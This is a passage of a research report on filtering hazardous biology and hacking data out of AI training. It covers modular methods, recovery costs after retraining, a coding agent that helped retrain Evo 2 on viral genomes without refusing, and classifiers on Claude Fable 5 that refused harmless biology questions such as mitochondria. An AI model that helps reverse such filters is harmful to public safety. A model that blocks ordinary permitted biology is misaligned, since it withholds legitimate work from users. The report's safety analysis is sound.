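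The case for gradient masking is stronger when labels are poor. To control the error rate exactly, the team trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the main weights. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have trained on all of it as usual.

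This works because training on the labelled Spanish has already made the reserved weights good at Spanish. Training on an unlabelled Spanish story then mostly adjusts those weights, although no rule requires it to. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the adjustments. The separation would probably be less clean for hazardous virology, because it shares most of its vocabulary and concepts with ordinary virology, while Spanish differs from English in almost every word.

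Retraining took 350 steps to restore the biology knowledge in the Wikipedia model trained with gradient masking, the same as in the strictly filtered model. It took 325 steps with the weak filter and 50 with RMU. The 350 steps used about 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two thirds of the amount in the original training data. Gradient masking was therefore only as resistant to this attack as strict filtering.

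In principle, the developer could also keep a copy with the reserved weights intact and give it to approved scientists. That copy was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85% even before the deletion. Looser rules cut that penalty to 30%, but they also lowered the penalty after deletion to 88%, below that of either filter.

### One training run for several kinds of user

GRAM makes separate versions its main purpose. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added four small modules to each layer of a model, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module is about a tenth as wide as the main block beside it, called the core. The layer adds up the outputs of whatever is switched on:

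layer output = core + *m*₁ × virology + *m*₂ × cybersecurity + *m*₃ × nuclear physics + *m*₄ × Lisp

Each *m* is 1 if the user may have that subject and 0 if not, so four modules allow 16 combinations.

During training, a virology paper always updates the virology module but updates the core only half the time. Updating the core more often would teach it more virology and weaken the separation. On ordinary text, the training program switches on a random module a fifth of the time, so that the core learns to work with or without a module.

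Roland and colleagues measured the results with a compute ratio. They recorded how an ordinary model's loss fell during training on all the data, then found the point at which it had reached the same loss as the model under test:

compute ratio = steps the ordinary model needed to reach the tested model's loss / steps it needed to reach its own final loss

An ideal model would have a ratio of at least 1 on every permitted subject and 0 on every removed one. The ratio is essentially the inverse of the compute slowdown, so a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a slowdown of 2.

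At 800 million parameters, one GRAM model closely matched five separately trained models while using a fifth of their combined training compute. One of the five was filtered to exclude all four subjects, and the others each kept a single subject. With the GRAM model's virology module switched on, virology reached a ratio of about 0.98. Switchable modules would largely solve the problem that a filtered model has the same abilities for everyone. A company could switch virology on for a vetted laboratory, or delete the module before publishing the weights.

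A simpler approach did nearly as well as GRAM. The team trained a model on the core data alone, froze it, and then trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each subject. Results were similar to GRAM's with one adapter in use, but switching on several at once usually made them worse, while GRAM's modules worked well together. GRAM also did better when labels were missing. When the team hid half the labels from 400-million-parameter models, the average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and adapters.

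Even 0.60 is a slowdown of only 1.7 times, far below 7,000, but the experiments differ too much for a fair comparison. Medicine was a large part of Rathi and Radford's data, so their unfiltered model learned a lot that filtering could remove. Each of Roland's four subjects supplied just 0.25% of the text, and much of what helps a small model predict a virology paper is ordinary English. Roland's team also labelled text by its source. They took Lisp out of the core's computer code but describe no similar step for web pages about viruses, so the core could still learn virology from those. Switching off the virology module therefore removes what the model gained from specialist papers, but not all of its virology knowledge.

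### Removable experts in existing models

All these methods require a new pretraining run. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues tried to move hazardous knowledge within models that had already learned it. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

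The REX method adds eight experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that are used much more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. In further training, the developer updates only the new experts on papers from the WMDP forget sets, and only the old experts on ordinary text. The developer then removes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

Jin and colleagues tested REX on WMDP itself and on much larger models than the other studies had used. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 35 billion parameters, scored 83.2% on WMDP-Bio before treatment. The treated model scored 80.8% with the new experts in place and 32.4% without them, so the experts held much of the knowledge. But before the round of RMU, removing the experts had lowered the score only to 62.9%. A good part of the final drop therefore came from RMU, which mostly suppresses knowledge.

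The team then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, leaving out the life sciences. The score of a model treated with RMU alone rebounded from 44.1% to 78.3%, while REX's rose only to 42.8%. But Jin and colleagues had put the new experts back before fine-tuning, so that the experts could absorb any returning biology, and removed them afterwards. This doesn't represent an attack on a published model, because the public version doesn't include those experts. When the team fine-tuned the model without them, its score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%. Since the training text contained no life-science material, much of the knowledge must still have been in the remaining weights.

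REX was also less precise than RMU. It lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%, while RMU left it unchanged. Most of the loss was in biology and health. On those subjects, another model, Intern-S2, scored 68.2% after REX and 85.8% after the same round of RMU without the removable experts. Moving knowledge after pretraining may suit a developer that can't afford to repeat pretraining, but these results don't show that it can replace keeping the knowledge out in the first place.

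### From small models to weapons knowledge

There is some evidence that these methods work better in larger models, which would make them more useful. Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown from both token and document filtering grew with every increase in size up to 1.8 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues found that less unlabelled Spanish leaked into the main weights as their models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but kept up on everything else. GRAM followed the same pattern.

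Roland's team suspects that small models gain mostly from learning how language works, which they can do from any text. Larger models have already learned that, so more of their gains on virology papers come from learning virology, and filtering removes those gains. The explanation is plausible and fits the results from different methods. Researchers have since studied the same question in models trained on protein sequences, for example in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

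The evidence is thinner for the largest models. Roland's team trained its 2-billion and 5-billion-parameter models only once each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology score with the module on did not fit the trend, which the team attributes to a change in how it combined training updates. Its chart shows a guess at the correct value. The larger models also seemed to resist fine-tuning better, but the attack was relatively weaker against them. It always used about half a million tokens per subject, which was about a fifth of the subject's original text for the smallest model and only 0.2% for the largest.

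The trend could also reverse if very capable models learn a lot from the few examples a filter misses, as Rathi and Radford warn. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in the training data. In that research, the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If missed hazardous documents have the same effect, a filter with a fixed error rate would protect larger models less, because they train on more text and more hazardous documents would get through.

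Labelling may become harder too. Rathi and Radford used Claude to help with labelling, and it was far more capable than any model they trained. A company training its most capable model yet has no such model to use. Medicine is also easier to recognise than weapons-relevant biology, where experts may disagree about whether a sentence is hazardous, and the hazard may come from combining several harmless sentences.

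The studies of gradient masking and GRAM rely on loss, which can't show whether the model would give someone useful help. The evidence for token filtering is stronger because Rathi and Radford also tested models on exams and written answers, though only in medicine.

Another problem is that their classifier looks for words about the unwanted subject, which aren't always the words that teach a model the most. *Bergson* (2026), which describes software for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data, takes a more direct approach. The researchers fine-tuned EleutherAI's strongly filtered model mostly on WMDP forget-set papers, then estimated how much each token had contributed to its performance on the corrected WMDP-Bio exam. Filtering out tokens by these estimates raised the model's loss on the exam by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for filtering at random. So the method can find the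 tokens that matter for this exam, at least in 130 million tokens of fine-tuning text, though pretraining a leading model involves trillions.

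## When does the removed knowledge come back?

Knowledge removed by even a precise filter can come back if someone trains the model on the withheld material, or if the model looks the material up or works it out during a task. The best measurements of retraining come from models trained on protein sequences instead of English. In October 2026, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and other institutions published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Their filters weakened the models on viral proteins and left them almost unchanged on others, but retraining restored the lost performance with less than $80 of computing.

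### Biological models and their missing viruses

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write a protein as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings. The training program hides some of the letters in each protein, and the model predicts them from the rest. Evolution tends to eliminate chains that don't work, so a model that predicts the hidden letters well has learned something about which changes a protein can tolerate. Scientists use such models to estimate the effects of mutations and to help design new proteins, including medicines.

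DNA and protein models can't hold a conversation, so developers can't train them to refuse requests as they would a chatbot. Developers also usually publish the weights, which leaves filtering the training data as the most common safeguard. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) describes two prominent examples. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They didn't want to spread the ability to design viruses that harm people. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed sequences found only in viruses, along with anything on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

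Evo 2 has no unfiltered version to compare it with, so nobody knows how well it would have handled those viruses without the filtering. The October study therefore trained its own pairs of models, each with one filtered and one unfiltered model.

### Training with and without viruses

The team used the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The full training set had about 49.5 million proteins. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viral families that infect humans, about 0.1% of the set. A broader one removed all viral proteins, about 0.9%. The broadest also removed non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones, bringing the total removed to 4.8%.

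Filtering proteins is much easier than filtering web pages. A public database records which organism each protein comes from, so the team could mostly look up what to remove, while Anthropic and EleutherAI had to train classifiers to predict which pages to remove.

The table shows what the models lost when the team removed all viruses. Loss measures how badly a model predicts hidden letters. The mutation score is the correlation between the model's ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The last column gives the computing cost of restoring performance on hidden letters after the broadest filter, based on the team's estimates of chip-hours and its price of $4 per chip-hour.

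| Parameters | Change in loss, viral proteins | Change in mutation score, viral proteins | Cost of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | +0.006 | +0.001 | Under $0.15 |
| 35 million | +0.019 | −0.002 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | +0.074 | −0.019 | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | +0.125 | −0.068 | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | +0.173 | −0.124 | $47–$79 |

This kind of loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so a rise of 0.173 multiplies perplexity by *e*^0.173, or about 1.19. For the largest model, this is equivalent to having 19% more equally likely options for each hidden letter. With the broadest filter, the increase was about 30%.

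On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by at most 0.008 in either direction, which is a change of less than 1% in perplexity. A third test measured how well the models predict which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. The 3-billion-parameter model's precision fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose by 0.6 points on others.

The filter caused almost no change on other proteins, but it removed virology as a whole, including the parts that vaccine designers need. The result therefore doesn't show that a filter can separate dangerous virology from useful virology. Black and colleagues warn that weakening a model on viruses may slow vaccine work, which matters most during a pandemic.

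### Most of the effect was in one family

Among virus families with at least 20 test proteins, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's added loss, although they made up only 18% of all viral proteins in the test (926 of 5,161). By a rough calculation, filtering doubled the model's perplexity on retroviruses and raised it by about 5% on the other viruses.

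The mutation tests had a similar pattern. In the largest model, the team could be confident of a decline only for the retrovirus family, where the average drop across six tests was 0.34. For the family that includes influenza, the average drop across nine tests was 0.018.

The likely reason is that a filter can only take away skill that a model would otherwise have gained. The unfiltered model was much better at retroviruses than at any other viral family, with a perplexity of about 2.9 compared with 5.2 for the next best family. In the 650-million-parameter model, removing all viruses raised the loss by 0.070 on pathogens that appear on government control lists, and by only 0.008 on influenza A. The average across all viruses therefore overstates how much the filter weakened the models on many of the viruses that worry biosecurity officials.

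ESM-2 is weaker on viruses than some other protein models, so filtering might remove more from a better design. The effect of filtering also grew with model size. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered models' mutation score on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered models' score rose by only 0.071. On other proteins, both gained about 0.23. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that larger language models also lose more to filtering. But the protein team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

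### Recovery for less than $80

To reverse the filtering, the team fine-tuned the models on the viral proteins it had withheld. It counted a model as recovered once its average score matched that of the unfiltered model of the same size. The 3-billion-parameter model recovered after 12 to 20 hours of training on one H100 chip. The range is wide because the team tested that model at only a few points during retraining. Twenty hours of this training is about 0.4% of the computation needed to pretrain the model.

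An attacker who retrained the model would sacrifice little of its performance on non-viral proteins. At 650 million parameters, retraining raised the loss on those proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 while closing a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 on viral proteins. Average scores on the mutation tests recovered, though scores on some individual tests remained below the unfiltered model's, by at most 0.136.

Restoring the removed knowledge costs more in larger models, and the team thinks the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. If the cost grew in proportion to size, restoring a model 30 times larger than the biggest in the study would cost only about $1,400 to $2,400. But it could grow faster than size, as it did in the study, where going from 150 million to 650 million parameters, a little over four times the size, raised the cost about nine to sixteen times.

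Some of the lost ability came back without any viral data. The team trained the filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap. In the Deep Ignorance study, by contrast, retraining language models on Wikipedia didn't change their exam scores. But learning how mutations affect proteins in general is much closer to the removed skill than an encyclopedia is to virology. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it kept most of its lead.

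### Earlier tests of Evo 2

Two teams had already retrained Evo 2 on viral genomes, with weaker results. Black and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter version, and its median perplexity on viruses left out of the retraining fell from 3.83 to 3.55. Both figures are fairly close to 4, the perplexity of random guessing among DNA's four letters. A control model retrained on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73, which was not a statistically significant difference from the main model.

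The retrained model did somewhat better at predicting the effects of mutations in a virus it had never seen. It scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a public tool built for that task scored 0.8. The experiment showed that retraining can bring back some ability, but someone who wanted that ability would have done better with the public tool.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) retrained Evo 2 on close relatives of a virus they had left out. Its perplexity on the missing virus fell to an ordinary level in less than one chip-hour. Recovery was much poorer for more distant relatives. In one family, perplexity fell by about 20% but stayed above the ordinary level, and in another it barely changed. A filter that removes single species is therefore easy to get around, while one that removes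 whole groups of related viruses leaves an attacker with more data to replace.

Wei and colleagues also found some useful information in Evo 2 without retraining it. They trained a simple predictor on the model's internal activity and a sample of laboratory measurements. Its rankings of viral mutations had a correlation of 0.159 with other measurements, about the same as for a protein model whose training data included viruses. But the predictor had learned from labelled examples of the same kind, and one built on Llama 3.1, a chatbot model that wasn't trained on DNA sequences, still scored about two thirds as high. So only part of the result is evidence that Evo 2 had learned about viruses despite the filter. Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest and don't think the model could readily be exploited for harm.

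### What $50 would buy against Deep Ignorance

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* also estimates the cost of the main attack against the filtered language models from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. One retraining run would take close to 10 hours on one H200 chip and cost about $50 at $5 an hour. This assumes that the 17 hours on two chips reported by O'Brien and colleagues covered all four of their runs. If each run took that long, one would cost $170, which still wouldn't stop a serious attacker.

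The two studies seem to disagree about whether 10,000 steps of fine-tuning can restore the removed knowledge. The protein team treats that as enough to recover what the language model had lost, and says that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as resistant to the same amount of fine-tuning. In a 2025 summary, O'Brien wrote that the retrained models had improved but were "still well below the no-filtering baseline".

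The original account is more reliable on this point. The attack by O'Brien's team cost $50 and recovered part of the knowledge. Nobody has measured how much it would cost to recover all of it.

The studies also measure recovery against different baselines. The protein team compared a retrained filtered model with an unfiltered model that had no further training. O'Brien's unfiltered model received the same retraining as the filtered ones and also improved, which raised the score they had to match. A filtered model could therefore reach the unfiltered model's original score, which might be all an attacker wants, and still count as resistant by O'Brien's standard.

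Both teams agree that the attack takes little compute in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in the original study that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount".

The $50 estimate covers only computing, for an attacker who already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model. O'Brien and colleagues guessed that assembling good text on hazardous biology could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

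For protein models, the withheld viral sequences are easy to obtain because they are in public databases, and the labels used to filter them out can also be used to find them. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results. Filtering works better as a barrier when the withheld material is scarce, scattered or hard to judge.

Training data can cost far more than computing. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. Determining the known structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion.

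They therefore want governments to restrict access to the most dangerous new pathogen data. The protein study gives this idea some support. When the team removed data on only some viral families, the model got worse mainly at those families, which suggests that data on other viruses couldn't easily make up for what was missing. However, restrictions can't do much about sequences that are already public.

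### Does an agent need to remember?

Retraining may soon be unnecessary for restoring removed knowledge. An AI agent can search the web, read papers, run software and reason at length about what it finds, so removing a fact from its weights may only mean that it has to look the fact up.

Even if a filter kept all the hazardous knowledge out of a model's weights, removed no legitimate science, and harmless retraining never restored what was removed, an agent built on the model could still find the knowledge online. To prevent that, the developer would have to train the model to refuse, or monitor what it reads and writes. But if those safeguards worked, they would also stop a model trained without the filter, so the filter would be redundant.

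A sufficiently capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from more basic facts, as scientists once did, even if that knowledge isn't online. It would use the same reasoning ability that makes it useful for other research, so a developer couldn't filter that ability out without ruining the model.

The search argument is persuasive for closed models with very good classifiers, but real classifiers sometimes fail. If a jailbreak gets past the classifier one time in a hundred, a model that can answer from memory is riskier than one that has to research the answer, because the research gives the classifier many more chances to detect the misuse. With open-weight models, an attacker can remove the classifiers and the refusals, so filtering isn't redundant, though it may still be inadequate.

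Looking things up is also harder than remembering them. In the Deep Ignorance open-book test, the filtered models did well because the prompt contained the right abstract. An agent doing its own research would have to know what to look for, tell good sources from bad ones and notice when a step was missing. Researchers could measure how much background knowledge helps by giving filtered and unfiltered agents the same search tools and long, harmless biology tasks.

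A model may be able to derive a general principle by reasoning, but many biological facts are results of experiments that could have come out differently. Reasoning alone won't reveal which of several plausible variants grows best in a dish. An agent would need the published result, a good predictive model or a laboratory. The protein models' failure to fill gaps from other viral families is weak evidence for this limit on reasoning, since those models don't reason or plan experiments as an agent can.

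O'Brien wrote in autumn 2026 that aggressive filtering "may work for a time" but wouldn't hold up as models improve, and criticised developers of open models for having barely begun to invest even in filtering.

### Who is stopped by a small obstacle

A safeguard that some people can break can still stop others. Righetti and colleagues describe data filtering in biological models as slowing or deterring adversaries without blocking them outright. Many people who would type a question into a chatbot don't know how to collect training data, rent chips and fine-tune a model. Some would learn, some would pay for help, and others would give up or attract attention while trying.

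If 1,000 people wanted a model's help with a weapon and only 20 of them could retrain the model, a filter that costs $50 to undo would still stop the other 980. But that estimate could be far too optimistic. The 20 who remain are probably the most capable and therefore the most dangerous, and if the model is open-weight, any one of them could upload a retrained copy that the others could use without knowing how to retrain it.

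Coding agents are also reducing the skill needed to restore removed knowledge. In the case study by Righetti and colleagues, Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, asked the agent Claude Code to help repeat the Evo 2 retraining experiment. The agent never refused. The work took one weekend, compared with several weeks for the expert who ran the first experiment, and cost about $760 in chip time and AI use. However, the model's improvement on viruses it hadn't trained on was not statistically significant.

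The comparison exaggerates the agent's contribution, because other researchers had published useful training code in the meantime. Lukosiute also already knew how to train AI models, so the weekend's work doesn't show what a complete beginner could do. The paper describes the actual risk from a retrained Evo 2 as low, since other public models already do better on viruses. But in the example above, if agents enabled 500 of the 1,000 people to retrain a model, the filter would stop only the other 500.

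The company that serves a coding agent can watch for people using the agent to retrain biological models on dangerous data, though the company would have to distinguish them from the many scientists who retrain such models for good reasons. That protection disappears if the attacker uses a capable open-weight coding agent instead.

Retraining that takes little compute helps a developer that keeps its weights private. The developer could pretrain one model on filtered data, offer that version to the public, and train a copy on the withheld material for vetted biologists. The protein results suggest that the copy might lose very little. After the team restored its 3-billion-parameter model and trained it further on laboratory measurements, the model's score on viral mutations was within 0.001 of that of an unfiltered model given the same training. As long as nobody stole the biologists' copy,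 a company could offer both versions without paying for two pretraining runs.

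## Did red-team findings change what developers train on?

Red-team findings have clearly changed who may use the strongest models and which biology questions those models answer. There is much less evidence that they changed pretraining data. OpenAI was filtering out weapons text more than a year before it rated any model High in biology, and Anthropic gave a company policy and the weakness of unlearning, not an uplift trial, as its reasons for its filtering experiment. The best-documented case of a developer finding a dangerous ability and then removing the data behind it comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it involved hacking rather than biology.

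### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anthropic reports that its models sometimes give expert-level answers about biological weapons |
| January 2024 | RAND and OpenAI find no statistically significant uplift |
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o, having filtered CBRN text out of its training data |
| September–October 2024 | Two studies show that retraining restores most of what unlearning removed |
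| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards |
| July 2025 | OpenAI gives ChatGPT Agent its first High rating in biology |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases gpt-oss, and both Anthropic and the Deep Ignorance team publish filtering studies |
| June 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 |
| October 2026 | Moonshot AI announces that it removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro |

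GPT-4o fits least well with the idea that alarming results led to filtering. In the model's system card, OpenAI listed CBRN among the kinds of material it filtered out and rated GPT-4o's biological risk as Low. The High ratings of 2025 came too late to explain that filter. OpenAI's January 2024 uplift study doesn't explain it well either, because GPT-4 gave participants only a small benefit that could have been due to chance.

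Outside experts probed GPT-4 for dangerous chemistry and biology before its release in March 2023. OpenAI said at the time that it had responded by collecting extra data to teach the model to refuse requests about making dangerous chemicals. So a red-team finding did change what OpenAI trained on, but only in refusal training. The same worry may have led the company to filter GPT-4o's pretraining data a year later. The dates fit, but OpenAI described the filter only as a way to reduce harmful content and hazardous information, and didn't connect it to a test.

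Anthropic's study was probably not a response to Claude Opus 4's uplift trial, although it came out three months after that model. Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write their test documents and to run their strongest classifier, even though Anthropic had released its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. A team that started work after the Opus 4 trial would probably have chosen a newer model. This evidence is only circumstantial, since researchers often keep using an older model for convenience.

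### The reasons developers gave

Chen and colleagues begin with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, which they say commits the company to limiting the spread of harmful information by its models. They then cite the failures of unlearning as their reason for wanting to act before training rather than after. They don't cite an uplift trial or a red-team result for any particular model. They also had in mind uses unrelated to weapons, such as filtering out research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive or sabotage its developers.

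Red-teaming could still have influenced Anthropic's researchers through the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, two months after it described a 150-hour red-teaming exercise with biosecurity experts. But the policy can't explain why the researchers chose filtering, because Anthropic could release Opus 4 under it with classifiers and tighter security. The researchers who ran the filtering experiment chose that method because unlearning was weak.

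*Deep Ignorance* connects red-team findings to filtering more directly. In it, O'Brien and colleagues cited the warnings that leading developers issued in 2025 about their newest models, and expected open-weight models with similar abilities to follow. In this case, findings about closed models helped motivate work on filtering. However, those findings were mostly precautionary ratings, and they motivated researchers building experimental models, not a company deciding what to put in a product.

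OpenAI's decision to publish the weights of gpt-oss seems to have influenced the training data more than any test result did. OpenAI already had the CBRN filter from GPT-4o, but for gpt-oss it also halved several biology datasets, which it hadn't done for the closed model o4-mini. Open release would explain the difference, since classifiers can protect only the closed model. OpenAI ran the malicious fine-tuning tests after pretraining the model, so their results can't have prompted the change.

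The failure of unlearning can't explain every case either. OpenAI must have had another reason to filter, because the two studies that showed this failure appeared several months after GPT-4o's release. Open release doesn't explain GPT-4o or Anthropic's experiment, since both companies were working on closed models.

By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had the most alarming red-team findings. If such findings were enough to make a developer filter its training data, these two companies should be filtering the most, but neither has published much that would show whether they are.

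### What the system cards disclose

OpenAI treats all three models in its GPT-5.6 family as High in biology. The training section of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes "safety classifiers" that reduce the use of harmful or sensitive content, and gives sexual material involving minors as the example. It doesn't mention biological weapons, although the equivalent passage for GPT-4o named CBRN. The wording doesn't show whether OpenAI stopped filtering weapons text or only stopped mentioning it. The second seems more likely, because the company reused the GPT-4o filter for gpt-oss in 2025.

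OpenAI gives far more detail about what it does after training. It added classifiers that read the activations of the two larger models and can stop an unsafe answer partway through, and it used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. Red-team findings routinely lead to changes in this part of the safety system. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, fixes it and tests again.

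The size of the jailbreak search also makes cost a less plausible explanation for the lack of evidence about filtering. Even counting each H100, the faster chip, as three A100s, the search used about 15 times as much computing as EleutherAI needed to pretrain one of its models.

Anthropic is no more forthcoming about its data. Its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 spends a few sentences on preparing the training data and mentions cleaning and filtering methods "including deduplication and classification" (Anthropic, 2026). Deduplication removes repeated text. Classification could mean a filter for weapons text like the one Chen and colleagues built, or just a program that discards badly written pages. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article about the launch, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment on medium-sized models and don't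 say whether Anthropic used the filter on any Claude model it released.

Google and Meta have used similarly broad language. In 2025, Google listed safety filtering as a step in preparing data for Gemini 2.5, and Meta said it used data filtering in pretraining Llama 4. Neither company named biology in those descriptions. Such descriptions don't show how many virology papers, if any, a developer removed.

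### One model with two sets of safeguards

With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's tests produced a more worrying result than before. The company placed Mythos 5 below its CB-2 threshold, but thought the model might already be able to stand in for top specialists in a few areas.

Anthropic writes that, to reduce the risk of uplift, it released Fable 5 with new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research. Its launch announcement gives the same reason, stating that the research biology skills of such models make that risk substantial. These statements clearly explain why Anthropic restricted access, but they don't show that it changed the training data.

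Fable and Mythos have the same weights. When a Fable user asks about a restricted subject in one of Anthropic's apps, the app sends the request to an older Claude Opus model and tells the user. Developers using the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted into automatic switching to the older model. Mythos users don't face the same restrictions. At first Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners that defend important software, while it prepared a separate programme for biologists. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing biomedical research could apply for the newest version.

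The two products have identical weights, so any text Anthropic removed before pretraining is missing from both, and data filtering can't explain the difference between them. Either Anthropic filtered out weapons text and the model's remaining knowledge and reasoning ability were still enough to worry the company, or it chose not to use its own filtering method on the most capable model it had trained.

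Developers have commercial and scientific reasons to avoid a broad filter. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) promotes the models' ability to propose new hypotheses in the life sciences and speed up the development of treatments. The skills that alarm red-teamers are often the same ones drug companies would pay for. A filter broad enough to remove them would make Mythos less useful to approved scientists, unless Anthropic paid for a second pretraining run or used removable modules.

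Unlike classifiers, a training-data filter would still have some effect if someone stole the weights. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biology skills, for example by theft, if it made a determined attempt, although Anthropic doesn't believe such states are prioritizing this. But a state with its own biologists could probably retrain a filtered model.

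### The complaints about blocked biology

Fable 5's classifiers blocked many harmless biology questions. Anthropic had said at launch that all the model's new safeguards together would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but people asking about biology triggered them much more often. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions, and that users complained of harmless requests stopping their sessions mid-task. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of blocked questions "(sometimes comically) broad" in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

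AIChief's *Claude Fable dodges the powerhouse of the cell* describes the model refusing to discuss mitochondria. Li and colleagues had used mitochondria as their example of general science that a safe model should keep.

On 7 August 2026, two months after the launch, Anthropic announced changes that had cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its own testing. It expected the biggest improvement in everyday questions, such as what a lab result or symptom means. The figure covers every switch, justified or not, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining switches are mistakes. Constantin reports that dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology stayed off limits, so the people with the strongest professional reason to ask still needed Mythos. Anthropic kept Fable 5's biological safeguards for Fable 5.1 in September.

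The episode helps explain why a company with a closed model would respond to a red-team finding with classifiers. Anthropic made its classifier's rules far too broad, heard about it from users almost immediately, and rewrote the rules within two months. Correcting the same mistake in a pretraining filter would have taken much longer.

### Hacking data in an open-weight model

Moonshot AI couldn't rely on classifiers for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it planned to publish the weights. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities during later training. It traced the improvement to security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed the security data from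 both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

It also compared versions of the model trained with and without the removals and published the results, which OpenAI had not done for the gpt-oss filters. Each version had to write working attacks on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software. The version trained without the removals succeeded on 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81.0%, so the removals doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. Maier points out that 81% is a high score for a model anyone can download, and that K3.1 Pro remains substantially better at the task than its predecessor.

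The small effect isn't surprising, because Moonshot started filtering late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it began with whatever K3 had already learned about security. Rathi and Radford had found that filtering loses most of its effect when it begins partway through training. Moonshot had also deliberately kept general programming skill, which accounts for much of a model's ability to attack software.

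In this case a capability finding led directly to a change in training data, and Moonshot acted on it because it planned to release the model openly. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company said it didn't want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot may also have been considering regulation. China had proposed banning exports of some AI hacking technology the week before the announcement, though that was too late for the draft to have prompted the retraining. Moonshot may also have wanted credit for a safety measure with a modest effect.

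AsiaOne and Maier describe no similar step for biology. One possible reason is that hacking is much easier to measure. A developer can give a model vulnerable software in a sealed environment, count the attacks that work, change the training data and count again. Nobody can do that with biological weapons, so a developer who removes biology data after a red-team finding may never know clearly whether that helped.

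Among American open-weight developers, OpenAI named biosecurity as a target of its filtering for gpt-oss. Maier suggests asking other developers, open and closed, to report a score with and without the removed data, as Moonshot did. Outsiders would learn far more from those scores than from a general statement about safety filtering, and companies wouldn't have to reveal which documents they had removed.

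### What the EU code asks for

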